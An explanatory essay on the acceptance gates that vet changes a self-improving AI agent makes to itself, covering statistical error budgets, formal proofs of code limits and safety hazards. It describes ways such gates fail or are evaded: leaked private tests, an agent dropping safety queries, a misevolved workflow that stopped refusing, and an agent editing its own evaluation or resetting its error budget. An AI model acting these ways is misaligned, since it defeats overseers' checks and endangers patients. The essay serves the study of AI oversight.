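A gate that rejects every proposed change never accepts a bad one, but it also prevents the agent from improving. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares several gates on question-answering and programming tasks. The experiments used two models and gave each agent 30 rounds to improve itself.

A "greedy" gate accepted any variant that scored higher on the validation tasks, but on average 45.59% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. Two stricter gates limited the chance of making even one false acceptance across all rounds. One never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

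Gao and colleagues propose a compromise called TRUST, which limits the expected *share* of accepted changes that are bad. After each accepted change, the gate can allow a higher risk of error in later tests, similar to the alpha-investing Feng and colleagues tried for medical software. Only 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted were not improvements, and the agents' scores rose by an average of 24.8 percentage points.

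That is a good result, but the greedy gate's average gain works out at about 23.6 points, so many of its mistakes must have done little harm. A simpler gate that tested each change separately, with no limit across rounds, gained about 22.4 points and made even fewer errors than TRUST. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its measured performance. With the experiment's settings, it limits the share of accepted changes that lose ten points or more to an average of no more than 30%. The guarantee also depends on an assumed limit to the bias from reusing validation tasks, which the researchers don't know how to measure exactly.

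Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations. Their total error budget cut the share of runs with any false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that had no effect, and the agent scored lower because the gate also rejected useful changes. For software that sorts office documents, I doubt the strict budget is worth the lower scores. For insulin dosing, one bad acceptance could kill someone, so a guarantee about the average share of bad changes would not be enough.

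### Proof instead of testing

The original idea, in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a Gödel machine, was to avoid errors altogether. The machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility, a measure of how well it would achieve its goals. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible version existed until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced the proof with tests.

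Its developers argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. An extra tool might improve one model's performance and worsen another's, and nobody can tell which from the code. Wu and colleagues write that formal proof can handle uncertainty, but somebody has to supply a mathematical model of the system and then find the proof.

Both objections are strong against proofs that a change makes an agent *better overall*, but much weaker against proofs that a piece of code never does one particular thing. Proofs of the second kind used to take specialists years for a large program. In 2026, AI systems can write them for real software, and a computer checks every step. An authority could therefore ask for such proofs from a self-rewriting agent, which would have been far too expensive a few years ago.

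Suppose the medication agent rewrites the tool that calculates antibiotic doses. The gate could require a proof that the new code never returns a dose above the limit for any weight, age and kidney result in the permitted ranges. The agent may write the proof itself, because a small, trusted checker rejects any proof with a faulty step. Proofs also don't use up an error budget, so if the checker is sound, the thousandth rewrite is as certain to stay within the limit as the first. The agent doesn't need 15,200 patients to show this.

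The same approach fails when the agent adds a sentence to its prompt. Nobody has a formal description of how the language model will respond to that sentence, so its effect can't be proved. It is better to put the limit in fixed code outside the agent, as in run-time assurance, and prove that code correct once.

### Hazards the gate doesn't test for

A gate can catch only the problems it checks for. The agent that stops sending queries about one antibiotic because pharmacists approved the last forty would still satisfy the proof about dose limits. A test on typical patients might show an improvement, since orders go through faster and the number of errors stays the same. But the next patient might take a blood thinner that interacts with the antibiotic. If neither the proof nor the test cases cover interactions, a gate that works as designed will still accept the change.

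The misevolution results are a real example of this. A gate that also measured refusals would have caught the harmful workflow, but someone would have had to think of measuring refusals for an agent whose job was to write code. If a change must pass every test, adding such tests doesn't raise the false-acceptance rate, because a change that is bad in any one way still has to get through the test for that fault. But the extra tests make it more likely that a good change fails one of them by chance. Safety tests also usually have to tolerate a small loss, which brings back bio-creep unless the gate compares each variant with the original as well as the latest version.

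Test cases can also leak. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed improvements could read the private tests for the task the parent agent had failed. The developers inspected the changes and found no sign that agents had memorised the answers. This arrangement is acceptable in research, but not for a gate that protects patients. Wu and colleagues require the agent to freeze each candidate before the gate draws the cases used to judge it.

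Finally, the agent must be unable to edit the gate. Wu and colleagues put four things outside its control: the program that scores the results, access to the test data, the code that issues certificates, and the record of how much error budget remains. That record is easy to overlook, but if restarting the agent reset the variant count to one, every bad variant would get the first variant's allowance of about 3%, and the chance that at least one of 20 passes would return to 46%.

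A separate computer, like the one that held the F-15's safety limits, would help, but the maker would have to test the separation again whenever the agent gave itself a new tool. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its own evaluation too. If an authority had approved the agent because of its gate, changing the evaluation would remove the basis for that approval, and the maker would have to apply again.
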